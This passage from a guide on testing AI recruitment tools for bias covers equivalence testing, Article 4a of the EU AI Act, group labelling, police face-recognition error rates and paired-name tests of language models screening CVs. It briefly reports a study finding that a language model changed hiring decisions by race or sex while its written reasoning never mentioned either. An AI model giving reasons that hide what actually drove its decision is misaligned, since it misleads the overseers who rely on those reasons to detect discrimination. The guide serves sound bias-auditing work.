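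Such a rule also gives the provider a reason to keep the test small, because a provider that tests more people is more likely to fail for a small gap. With 5,000 qualified people in each group, the difference between rates of 80% and 78% is statistically significant, so a tool with a two-point gap would fail.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, until the data show otherwise. Medicines regulators use the same approach to check that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream much as the original does. With a tolerance of five points and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a tool whose gap is exactly at the limit, the tool passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test allows a 5% error at each end.

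In the small test, the 90% interval runs from about 0 to 20 points, so the tool does not pass. The true gap may still be below five points, but prEN 18283 requires the provider to show that the tool is acceptable, and this test doesn't show that. In the large test, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the tool passes.

The provider can work out in advance how many people it needs. Suppose the true rate is 80% in both groups and there are n qualified people in each. The standard error is then √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n). For the interval to fit inside the tolerance, the measured gap must be smaller than 0.05 − 1.645 × standard error. The provider also wants a fair tool to have a 90% chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test. When the true gap is zero, 90% of measured gaps fall within 1.645 standard errors of zero. Both conditions hold if:

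0.05 = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error

This gives a standard error of about 0.0152 and leads to the sample size:

n = 3.29² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 1,390

At that size, the measured gap has to be below about 2.5 points. The required number rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks:

| Tolerance | Qualified people needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 350 |
| 5 points | about 1,390 |
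| 3 points | about 3,850 |
| 2 points | about 8,660 |

These figures assume that the tool has no gap. If the true gap is two points, the provider needs about 3,050 qualified people in each group to have the same chance of passing with a tolerance of five points. A one-sided test, which checks only that women do no worse than men by more than the tolerance, needs about 1,100 when there is no gap, but it doesn't check for bias against men, whom the law also protects from sex discrimination.

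The numbers refer to qualified people, not all applicants. If one woman in five is qualified, the provider needs nearly 7,000 female applicants to find 1,390 qualified ones. The running example's test set has 5,000 applications. If half come from women, it contains about 500 qualified women, which supports a tolerance of only about eight points even with as many qualified men. Choosing eight points because the data allow nothing tighter would base the limit on what is convenient to test rather than on the harm to applicants. It would be better to keep the limit of five points and collect more data.

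A provider that tests many groups needs larger samples than the table suggests, or it will often fail fair tools. If a tool must pass all ten comparisons, the risk of approving one that breaches the tolerance in at least one of them stays at 5% or less. But a fair tool with a 90% chance of passing each comparison would pass all ten only about 35% of the time if the results were independent.

### Choosing the measure after the results

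In the worked case, a provider that chose its measure after seeing the results could report either a gap of zero in true positive rates or a gap of 21 points in selection rates. Both figures are correctly calculated from the tool's decisions on the same 2,000 applicants, but a reader who saw only the zero would have no reason to suspect the other figure.

Running more tests also makes a wrong pass more likely. Suppose the provider tries four measures on five pairs of groups, and every true gap lies exactly at the tolerance. Each of the 20 equivalence tests has a 5% chance of passing wrongly. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Measures calculated from the same CVs overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

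After a disappointing result, the provider could change more than the measure. It could move an age band from 50 to 55, change the cut-off score for a recommendation, exclude "incomplete" CVs or redefine who was qualified. It could also keep adding applicants and stop on the first day the tool passed. Before the test, the provider should therefore fix and record the measure and its tolerance, the groups, the cut-off, the definition of "qualified", the exclusions, the sample size and the confidence level.

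A date on that record gives only partial protection, because by the final test the developers have usually seen the tool's results on the validation set and may already know which measure makes it look best. A reviewer should check that the reasons for choosing the measure follow from the harm to applicants and would make sense to someone who had not seen any results.

The provider can still examine the data afterwards. If a tester notices that the tool rejects most applicants who trained abroad, the provider now knows of a risk and has to deal with it under Article 9, whether or not the bias profile mentioned that group. An unplanned analysis can therefore justify holding back a tool, but not passing one that failed its planned test. If the provider later concludes that a different measure would have been better, it should record the change and its reasons, keep the original result in the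 file, and run the new test on CVs that nobody has used before.

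## Getting test data that can show bias

Testers can check a limit on the gap between two groups only if they know who belongs to which group. CVs rarely state an applicant's ethnicity, religion or health, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids organisations from processing such information. Its list of "special categories" also includes sexual orientation, political opinions, trade union membership, and genetic and biometric data. Age and sex are not on the list, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. The provider of the CV tool can therefore compare women with men, or older with younger applicants, under the ordinary data protection rules. The provider usually needs a specific exception to test how the tool treats black, Muslim or disabled applicants.

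### The exception for bias testing

Article 4a(1) of the AI Act allows the provider of a high-risk system to "exceptionally" process special categories of data, but only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases covered by Article 10. The provider must meet six conditions, all at the same time. The exception was originally in Article 10(5), and earlier commentary, such as *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), cites it there. The 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and inserted Article 4a.

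| Condition | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. | The provider first considers invented CVs and group totals. |
| (b) Technical measures limit re-use, and security and privacy protection is state of the art, including pseudonymisation. | The file on ethnicity contains codes instead of names, and the sales department's software cannot open it. |
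| (c) Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and a duty of confidentiality. | Two named testers can open the file, and a log records each visit. |
| (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them. | The provider does not send the labels to its language model supplier. |
| (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. | The labels have a deletion date from the day of collection. |
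| (f) The processing records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data would not do. | The provider writes down why invented CVs could not answer the question. |

On a literal reading, condition (d) prevents an employer that relies on Article 4a to record its applicants' ethnicity from passing the answers to the software provider. The provider would have to collect its own ethnicity data, or ask the employer to run the comparison and return only totals.

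The second paragraph extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The suspected bias must be likely to have one of the effects listed in Article 10, such as harm to fundamental rights. The paragraph expressly creates no duty to look for bias. An employer may therefore test the CV tool on its own applicants but does not have to. The provider must still examine its data under Article 10.

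Article 4a is already in force, although the rules for CV tools apply only from December 2027. According to recital 9 of the amending law, providers need the permission early so they can prepare.

### The objections and the legislators' answer

The Commission had proposed a weaker standard, under which processing needed only to be "necessary". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the wider permission in principle, because a biased system can harm more people after release than testing does beforehand. But they wanted the strict necessity standard restored, examples of systems outside the high-risk class that would justify using such data, and the permission limited to cases where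 the possible harm is serious enough.

The Council and the Parliament both restored the strict necessity requirement, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Recital 9 now gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences. The legislators did not add a separate test of seriousness. The maker of an unlisted system has to show that a bias is likely to have one of the listed effects, and "a negative impact on fundamental rights" could be fairly small.

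Nine civil-society organisations, including Amnesty International, still opposed the result in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They fear that using sensitive data will become normal in AI development. They also regard pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, as weak protection, since AI tools can often identify the people anyway. For example, the list of employers and dates in a CV may identify someone without a name. Finally, they worry that regulators will find misuse harder to detect in systems outside the high-risk class, because most of the Act's requirements do not apply to those systems.

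The legislators answer in recital 9 that finding bias is itself a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination, and that everyone who uses the permission must observe the same safeguards. This reasonably answers the objection of principle, but it does less about enforcement, which falls mainly to data protection authorities that may not know the processing is taking place. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. An EDPB legal officer quoted in IAPP's *A view from Brussels* said the guidelines would cover bias detection and include concrete examples.

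### Asking people

The most direct way to learn applicants' ethnicity or disability is to ask them on a voluntary form that is separate from the CV and never shown to the tool. A provider without access to applicants can recruit volunteers to supply a real CV and the same personal details, although volunteers may differ from the people who apply for jobs.

The main error comes from people who don't answer. Suppose the tool recommends 50% of 1,000 white applicants and 40% of 1,000 black applicants, and applicants receive the form after the decision. Among white applicants, 70% reply whatever the result, so their measured selection rate is still 50%. Among black applicants, 80% of those recommended reply, but only 50% of those rejected do. The provider then has answers from 320 recommended and 300 rejected black applicants, a selection rate of 52%. The tool appears to favour black applicants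 slightly, although their true rate is ten points lower than that of white applicants.

Asking before the decision removes the most obvious cause of this error, but people who expect discrimination may still decline to answer. The provider knows the tool's recommendation for everyone, so it can at least check whether people who answered got better recommendations than people who did not.

### Linking to official statistics

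A national statistics office may already have records of where people or their parents were born. The provider, or a public body that uses the system, can send the office a file of decisions. The office links each decision to its own records in a secure environment and returns only totals for each group, so nobody outside the office sees an individual's origin.

Auditors in the Netherlands used official statistics to examine an algorithm used by DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Between 2012 and 2023, the algorithm scored more than 350,000 students on the risk that they were wrongly claiming to live away from their parents. It used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. According to Holstege and colleagues, students with a non-European migration background were nevertheless treated unequally for over ten years. The government apologised and announced €61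 million in compensation.

Statistics Netherlands rounded its totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Rounding hardly matters for groups of thousands, but it can make comparisons of small groups unreliable. If a table shows 20 people, 10 of them flagged, the real figures could be 10 out of 24 or 14 out of 15, so the rate could be anywhere from 42% to 93%. The official definition of origin also limits what a test can find. The Dutch figures counted students who were born outside Europe or had at least one parent born outside Europe, so a student whose grandparents had immigrated did not count, even if a recruiter would react to the surname.

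The method suited DUO's algorithm unusually well. The algorithm used three characteristics, with only 160 known combinations, and gave all students with the same combination the same score, so the auditors could work from the make-up of each group. A CV tool can give every applicant a different score, so the provider would have to submit the individual decisions for linking. National rules may not allow a private company to do that.

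### Inferring groups from names and postcodes

Software can estimate a person's ethnicity from how common their surname is in each ethnic group and the ethnic makeup of their postcode. The tester then usually assigns each person to the most likely group. This doesn't require anyone's cooperation, but the law on sensitive data still applies because the purpose is to record a particular person's probable ethnicity.

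Suppose 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants use the CV tool, which recommends 50% and 40% of them. The software recognises 80% of the minority applicants and wrongly puts 5% of the majority in the minority group. That gives 800 correct and 450 incorrect minority labels, so only 64% of the people labelled "minority" belong there. Of those labelled "majority", 97.7% do. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the tool's decisions, then:

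measured gap = true gap × (0.64 + 0.977 − 1) = 10 × 0.617 ≈ 6.2 points

The software labels 93.5% of all applicants correctly, but its errors shrink the measured gap from ten points to just over six. A true gap of seven points would be measured as 4.3, so with a large enough sample the tool would pass a test with a tolerance of five points. The effect is much worse for rare groups, because even a low error rate among the majority can place more people in the group by mistake than actually belong to it.

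| Minority share of applicants | Correct "minority" labels | Measured gap when the true gap is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 7.7 points |
| 10% | 64% | 6.2 points |
| 2% | 25% | 2.4 points |

A provider that knows these error rates can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the same factor. To learn the rates, it needs a sample of applicants who stated their own ethnicity. The correction also magnifies the statistical uncertainty, so with a factor of 0.617, the test needs about 2.6 times as many people for the same precision.

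The Dutch case shows the same pattern in practice. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) reports that early investigations of DUO relied on last names and assessments. After the official statistics arrived, the education minister wrote that they suggested the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought". Mislabelling would explain the difference, but the investigations may also have differed in other ways.

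Name-based labels can also exaggerate a gap, so a provider cannot assume that the real gap is always larger than the measured one. Suppose the CV tool reacts to the surname itself and recommends 30% of people with a typical minority name and 50% of everyone else. Because the labels follow the names exactly, the measured gap is 20 points. In the same population of 10,000, the true rates are 34% for the minority and 49% for the majority, a gap of 15 points.

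### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are invented records. A generator, often an AI model, learns patterns from real CVs and produces new CVs, or a tester writes them by hand and assigns each to a group. Condition (a) of Article 4a mentions synthetic data, so the provider has to consider them before using real sensitive data.

Synthetic applicants work well for testing a single detail, such as how the tool reacts when only the first name changes. They are much weaker at estimating the difference in selection rates between groups of real applicants, because that depends on how often each detail occurs in each group. Suppose the tool recommends 60% of applicants without an employment gap and 30% of applicants with one. If 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap, the true selection rates are 51% for women and 57% for men. If the generator gives a gap to only 20% of women, their rate rises to 54%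 and the measured difference falls from six percentage points to three.

The provider needs real data on the same groups to check that the generator has the proportions right. This data is easy to obtain for sex, but for disability it may be the same data that the synthetic CVs were supposed to replace, which is a good reason to record under condition (f).

### Searching for bias without group labels

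A provider with no labels can still look for groups of people the system treats unusually. Holstege and colleagues tried this on DUO's algorithm. Their program began with all students in one cluster and repeatedly split the cluster in which the "high risk" marking varied most. It used 80% of the students to form the clusters and the remaining 20% to check whether the differences were due to chance.

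For 2014, the program sorted 214,599 students into three clusters. DUO's algorithm had marked 50% of students in the worst-treated cluster as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Students in the worst-treated cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. Using the official totals, the researchers estimated that 41% of them had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other clusters.

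This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the program sorted students by the same three characteristics as DUO's algorithm, so it partly rediscovered that algorithm's rule. Without the official totals, the auditors would have learnt that vocational students living near their parents were at a disadvantage, but could only have guessed at the connection with origin. For the CV tool, such a search might reveal that people with foreign diplomas score badly, and the provider would then know which labels to collect next. Holstege and colleagues likewise treat the result as a starting point for human experts, since clusters alone cannot establish unlawful discrimination.

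### Matching the place and people of use

Correct labels don't help if the test set doesn't represent the people who will apply through the tool. The provider should compare the test set with those applicants rather than with the general population, because the two differ. For example, women may be half of a region's residents but a small minority of its applicants for welding jobs.

If the provider sells the CV tool to Spanish hospitals, it can ask a few of them for totals of recent applicants by job, region, age, sex and language, and compare them with the same totals for its test set. It should check combinations too, such as women over 55. It also needs to know how the CV archive was compiled. If employers kept only the CVs that passed a first reading, the test set omits anyone unfairly rejected at that stage.

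The provider can also train a small model to distinguish test CVs from recent real applications. With equal numbers of each, guessing is right half the time. If the model is right 85% of the time on CVs it has not seen, the two sets clearly differ. The provider then has to find out how they differ, because the difference may be harmless, such as a different file format, or important, such as too few part-time careers among the test CVs.

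### Enlarging small groups and weighting back

A test set that mirrors the applicant pool may contain too few members of a small group to reach the sample size the tolerance requires. The usual solution is to oversample, which means including more people from that group than its share of applicants. They have to be new people, because copying the same 50 CVs twenty times adds no information.

Oversampling distorts the overall figures, so the provider corrects them with weights:

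weight = share among real applicants / share in the test set

Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants, and the provider raises it to half of the test set. Each member of the group has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and everyone else has a weight of 1.9. If the tool is 70% accurate for the small group and 90% accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy is 80% unweighted and 89% weighted. Employers would see the weighted figure. The accuracy for each group doesn't change if the provider chose people at random within each group.

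A provider often can't collect extra test data that matches the real applicant pool. Suppose it finds 1,000 extra minority CVs to test a recruitment tool, with 80% for warehouse jobs and the rest for office jobs, while only 30% of real minority applicants want warehouse jobs. The tool recommends 60% of the warehouse applicants and 20% of the office applicants. The raw selection rate for the minority group is 52%, but it falls to 32% when the results are weighted to match the jobs real applicants want.

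Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted people now determine much of it. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here, the 1,000 CVs give only about as much precision as 390 randomly chosen ones. Weights also cannot represent people who are missing from the test set, so if it contains no blind applicants, no calculation will show how the tool treats them.

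### Labels that carry past discrimination

A bias test based on error rates also needs to know the right answer for each person, and past discrimination may have shaped the recorded answers. In the best-known example, from 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. The developers had used cost as a stand-in for need. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated black patients as healthier than they were. A tester who compared predicted costs with actual costs could have found the predictions accurate for both groups and missed the problem.

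The CV tool's test data counts applicants as qualified if recruiters invited them to interview. The provider can measure how often this label misses qualified applicants by having a panel reassess a random sample of those not invited, without seeing names, photographs or the original decisions. Suppose the panel reviews 200 men and 200 women from this group and considers 10 of the men and 30 of the women qualified. The labels would then be wrong for 5% of the men and 15% of the women not invited, and the provider should relabel the test set before calculating any true positive rate. Panel members may share the recruiters' prejudices, so they need written criteria based on the job, and the provider should check how often they disagree about applicants in each group.

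Employers know later job performance, a seemingly more objective label, only for people they hired. DUO had a similar gap in its records. Holstege and colleagues had evidence of who was entitled to a grant for only 3,179 of 298,882 students. The agency had reviewed those students by hand, and had used the risk category to help decide whom to investigate. The researchers therefore compared how often the algorithm marked each group as high risk.

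### Why a test set wears out

Article 3 of the Act, in the 2024 text kept by AGORA, defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system. A test set loses some of that independence each time developers use its results to decide what to change.

Suppose the developers build 20 versions of the CV tool, all with a true gap of five points in true positive rates, and test each on the same 1,390 qualified people per group. Each measured gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 versions would on average show a gap of about two points, low enough to pass a tolerance of five. On new CVs, its gap would return to about five. Because the versions are tested on the same CVs, they share some of their errors and the real effect is smaller, but it always favours the version the developers choose.

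Developers can also make a test set less reliable without using it to choose between versions. If they read the CVs that the tool misjudged and write instructions to handle them, those CVs no longer show how the tool will treat new applicants. If they send test CVs to a hosted language model, the supplier may use them in training if the contract allows it. Applicants also change over time, so a set from 2026 will be less representative of the people who apply in 2029.

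A provider can slow this down by having someone outside the development team hold the final test set, log every use, and tell the developers only whether the tool passed. It can also divide the set into sealed parts and open a new one for each major version, if each part is large enough for the planned test.

Condition (e) of Article 4a adds a deadline for deletion. Testers normally want to repeat old tests after every change, but the provider cannot keep ethnicity or disability labels indefinitely for that purpose. It can keep the totals, the test program and the reasons for its choices, but after deletion neither the provider nor an inspector can recalculate the result from individual records. A provider that expects to retrain the CV tool every year should therefore plan and budget for new labels as well as new CVs.

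## Running the bias tests

A bias test measures one version of a system at one setting, so the provider first freezes both. For the CV tool, this means freezing the cut-off score for a recommendation and everything the provider keeps under version control. If the developers change any of these partway through, the early and late results will come from different versions or settings.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec's face-matching software in version 5.5, the version UK police were using to search their national database. The current version was already 5.9, and Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Even if that is true, a test of version 5.9 would not have shown how biased the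 police searches were.

After freezing the version, the provider compares single groups, then combinations of characteristics, then pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. The last test covers the system together with the person who acts on its output.

### Error rates by group at five settings

The police software compares a photograph of an unknown person, such as a frame from a security camera, with custody photographs. It returns the faces whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. Its false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone.

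The laboratory, which is the UK's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own picture among about 180,000 custody images, and 3,914 without it. The false positive rates were:

| Person in the photograph | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
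| Women | 41.7% | 18.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Men | 23.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
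| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aged 12–20 | 33.8% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Aged 21–29 | 44.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Aged 30–41 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aged 42 and over | 15.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.90, the software found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of black people who were in the database, a difference that a tester who looked only at false positives would miss. At 0.80, the three true positive rates were within one point of each other. With a tolerance of five points on both rates, the software fails at 0.80 because of its false positives and at 0.90 because of its true positives. Of the five settings, only 0.85 keeps every measured gap within the tolerance. At 0.85, however, the software found 99.6% of Asian men and 95.3% of black men, and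 with so few volunteers the confidence interval for that gap would almost certainly extend beyond five points.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a true positive rate of over 99% at the police's operating setting. The laboratory measured 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the police were probably using about 0.80 or lower. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system. Police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the order a month later when forces complained of fewer leads. According to Wilding and Boffey, the share of searches with a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

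If an employer can change the CV tool's cut-off, a good test result at one cut-off may not hold at another. The provider should test every cut-off that employers can choose, or restrict them to the range it has tested.

The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, from Idemia, which scores matches on its own scale. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, but gaps between groups appeared outside that range. At 7727, it found 95.3% of black men and 90.2% of black women, whereas the Cognitec software at 0.90 had missed more black men than black women. In an earlier test of live face recognition by the same laboratory, differences between groups also depended on the threshold, with none significant at 0.6 or above, according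 to MCTD, a Cambridge research centre.

These figures do not apply directly to police work. The national database holds about 19 million images, over 100 times as many as the test database, and more faces mean more chances of a false match at the same threshold. The test photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed.

### Counting people and combining characteristics

Each group's rate needs a confidence interval based on the number of people, because searches using photographs of the same volunteer tend to succeed or fail together. At 0.80, treating every search for black volunteers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, but the National Physical Laboratory reports 1.5. Similarly, if a language model scores each CV 20 times, the interval should be based on the number of CVs.

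Confidence intervals also show which comparisons are unreliable. Wilding and Boffey wrote that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for black women as for white women at certain settings. At a setting of 0.80, the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, but the 0.1% probably reflects one false match in about 800 searches. A second false match would have halved the ratio. The difference of nearly ten percentage points is much better supported, since the 95% interval for black women runs from about 5% to 15%.

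Testing by sex and by ethnicity separately would have missed how high the false positive rate was for black women. It was nearly twice the rate for black people as a whole and more than 20 times the rate for black men. Among Asian volunteers, the measured rate was higher for men than for women, so a tester could not have predicted the rates for each combination of sex and ethnicity from the separate results.

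The laboratory also estimated who would be affected by false matches in practice, by reweighting its searches to match the people whom police in England and Wales arrest. A false match puts at risk the person whose custody photograph the software returns, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search. After the reweighting, at a threshold of 0.70, black women made up 9% of the top false matches but about 1% of the people arrested. White men made up 29% of the false matches and 69% of arrests. The equivalent for the CV tool is to weight the results to match each employer's applicants and count the people affected.

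### False alarms in many comparisons

When no real difference exists, a significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons, on average. If the provider compares 40 groups of applicants with everyone else and the CV tool treats them all alike, it can expect two false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the comparisons are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 40 must meet a threshold of 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, but a real gap that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time would now be detected only about a third of the time.

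The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The tester sorts the m comparisons from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no real difference. The tester then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k/m × 5%, and flags the first k comparisons. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged gaps should be false alarms.

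The National Physical Laboratory did not correct its results, noting that corrections can hide real differences. Applying both methods to its 12 main comparisons shows what they would have changed:

| Comparison | p-value | Uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives by ethnicity | below 0.001 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| False positives by ethnicity | below 0.001 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
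| False positives, black women and black men | below 0.001 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| False positives by age | 0.005 | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| False positives by sex | 0.025 | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Seven others | above 0.05 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The difference between women and men is no longer statistically significant after either correction, but it is hardly a false alarm, since it comes largely from the very high rate for black women.

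To avoid missing real gaps, the provider can use corrections only to decide which gaps to investigate first, and retest every gap that was significant before correction on new CVs. A false alarm has only a one-in-40 chance of reappearing in the same direction. The corrections do not apply to the pass rule, which requires the provider to show that each planned gap is within its tolerance. The laboratory's own criteria are weaker here because they count a system as equitable if a difference is not statistically significant. At 0.90, the software found 90.1% of black women and 83.0% of black men. That seven-point gap counts as equitable because its p-value is 0.051.

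### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired-input test, the tester makes two copies of a CV that differ in one detail, usually the name, and compares the system's decisions. For example, a tester might take 1,000 CVs and give one copy of each a typical German name and the other a typical Turkish name.

| | Turkish-named copy recommended | Turkish-named copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| German-named copy recommended | 450 | 50 |
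| German-named copy rejected | 20 | 480 |

Only the 70 pairs with different decisions affect the gap:

gap = (50 − 20) / 1,000 = 3 points

standard error = √(50 + 20 − (50 − 20)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.83 points

Two separate groups of 1,000 applicants would give a standard error of 2.2 points, so an unpaired test would need about seven times as many CVs to match the paired test's precision. The paired test's 90% interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points, which is within a tolerance of five. But a paired test should have a stricter tolerance than a comparison of real applicants. The two copies have identical qualifications, so the name is the only explanation for a consistent difference, and a worse result because of a Turkish name looks very much like direct discrimination.

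If the tool uses a language model, some decisions will differ by chance, so the tester should also run pairs of identical copies. If 60 of 1,000 such pairs get different decisions, randomness explains most of the 70 changes above, but it doesn't explain why 50 favour one group and 20 favour the other.

A name can suggest age, social class, religion or mother tongue as well as ethnicity. If the German names are typical of people in their twenties and the Turkish names of people in their fifties, the test may be measuring age bias. A careful tester uses many names for each group, asks people what they infer from each one, and matches the lists on age and class. Comparing two lists of German names from different social classes shows how much of the effect class alone could produce.

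A name swap can also change too little, because it leaves other cues in place. The copy with the Turkish name still lists a village school in Bavaria and a German carnival club, whereas real applicants with Turkish names may list a degree from Ankara or volunteering at a mosque. The tool might ignore the name but react to such details, which the test would miss. A name swap also misses indirect effects. If the tool penalises employment gaps, changing "Thomas" to "Julia" leaves the gap in both copies, so the scores stay equal even though more women than men have such gaps. Passing a paired test therefore cannot replace comparing real groups.

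Testers can avoid the ambiguity of names by stating the characteristic. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, did this with ten real emergency cases. They described each patient as black, white, Hispanic or Asian, ran each version ten times on five language models, and recorded how high each model ranked the three diagnoses that experts considered most important. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences, while Grok 3 showed eight. With only ten runs per version, a non-significant result is weak evidence of equal treatment. When the researchers asked the models to invent typical patients, all five, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, produced racial distributions that differed significantly from the real ones.

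### Language models that screen CVs

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how much the result of a paired test depends on its context. The researchers took 111 real IT CVs, changed the names to suggest a black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to invite the applicant to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

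With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer would. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. For some combinations of model, company and instruction, the difference in interview rates reached 15 points.

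All the gaps favoured black over white applicants and women over men. Removing phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds made little difference, although they had seemed a likely cause. A provider that tested only for bias against the groups it expected to be disadvantaged would have missed these gaps, and EU law also protects white and male applicants.

A provider can't check for bias by reading the tool's stated reasons. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and found no mention of race or sex in its written reasoning.

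The researchers also tested a cue that remains when names are removed. They added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, using two historically black colleges and two mainly white ones of similar standing in the same cities. The models favoured applicants from the historically black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or specialism, but suppressing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the effect, which suggests that race was much of the reason for it.

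The study used American names, two racial groups, one sector and no detailed job descriptions, and its models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of its gaps should not be assumed to hold for current models. The lack of job descriptions may also matter, since Karvonen and Marks note that a larger study that included them found gaps of only one or two points. The method still applies. The provider of the CV tool should run its paired tests inside the complete prompt that employers will use, with real company descriptions and the strictest selection rule it permits, and repeat the tests for several employers.

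### Testing the tool and the recruiter together

In the recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues examined, personnel staff make the final decision. Providers often expect such staff to catch the tool's mistakes. The Home Office made a similar argument about face matching. Its *Summary* says a trained user and an investigating officer must visually check every possible match. The laboratory had not tested these safeguards, but the *Summary* says police are confident that they protect the public from the bias.

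Police inspectors later found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and not evidence, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software. An inspection can't measure how many errors human review removes, but these findings are a good reason not to assume it removes them all.

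Human review can widen a gap while improving the overall result. For example, the CV tool might recommend 440 of 500 qualified men and 400 of 500 qualified women, a gap of eight points. If recruiters then review the rejections and approve 30 of the 60 men but only 20 of the 100 women, the final rates are 94% and 84%. More people of both sexes get through, but the gap grows to ten points.

To measure how a hiring tool affects recruiters' decisions about men and women, the provider can ask recruiters to judge past applications that an expert panel has already assessed. Each recruiter sees the tool's recommendations for a random half of the CVs and judges the rest without them. Some recommendations are deliberately wrong, equally often for men and women. The provider then compares how often recruiters correct these errors for each group, and how their decisions differ with and without the tool.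 Because recruiters vary, 20 recruiters judging 50 CVs each give better evidence than two judging 500 each.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

When a test finds a gap between groups, the provider can follow the applications from the file reader to the final decision to see where it first appears.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
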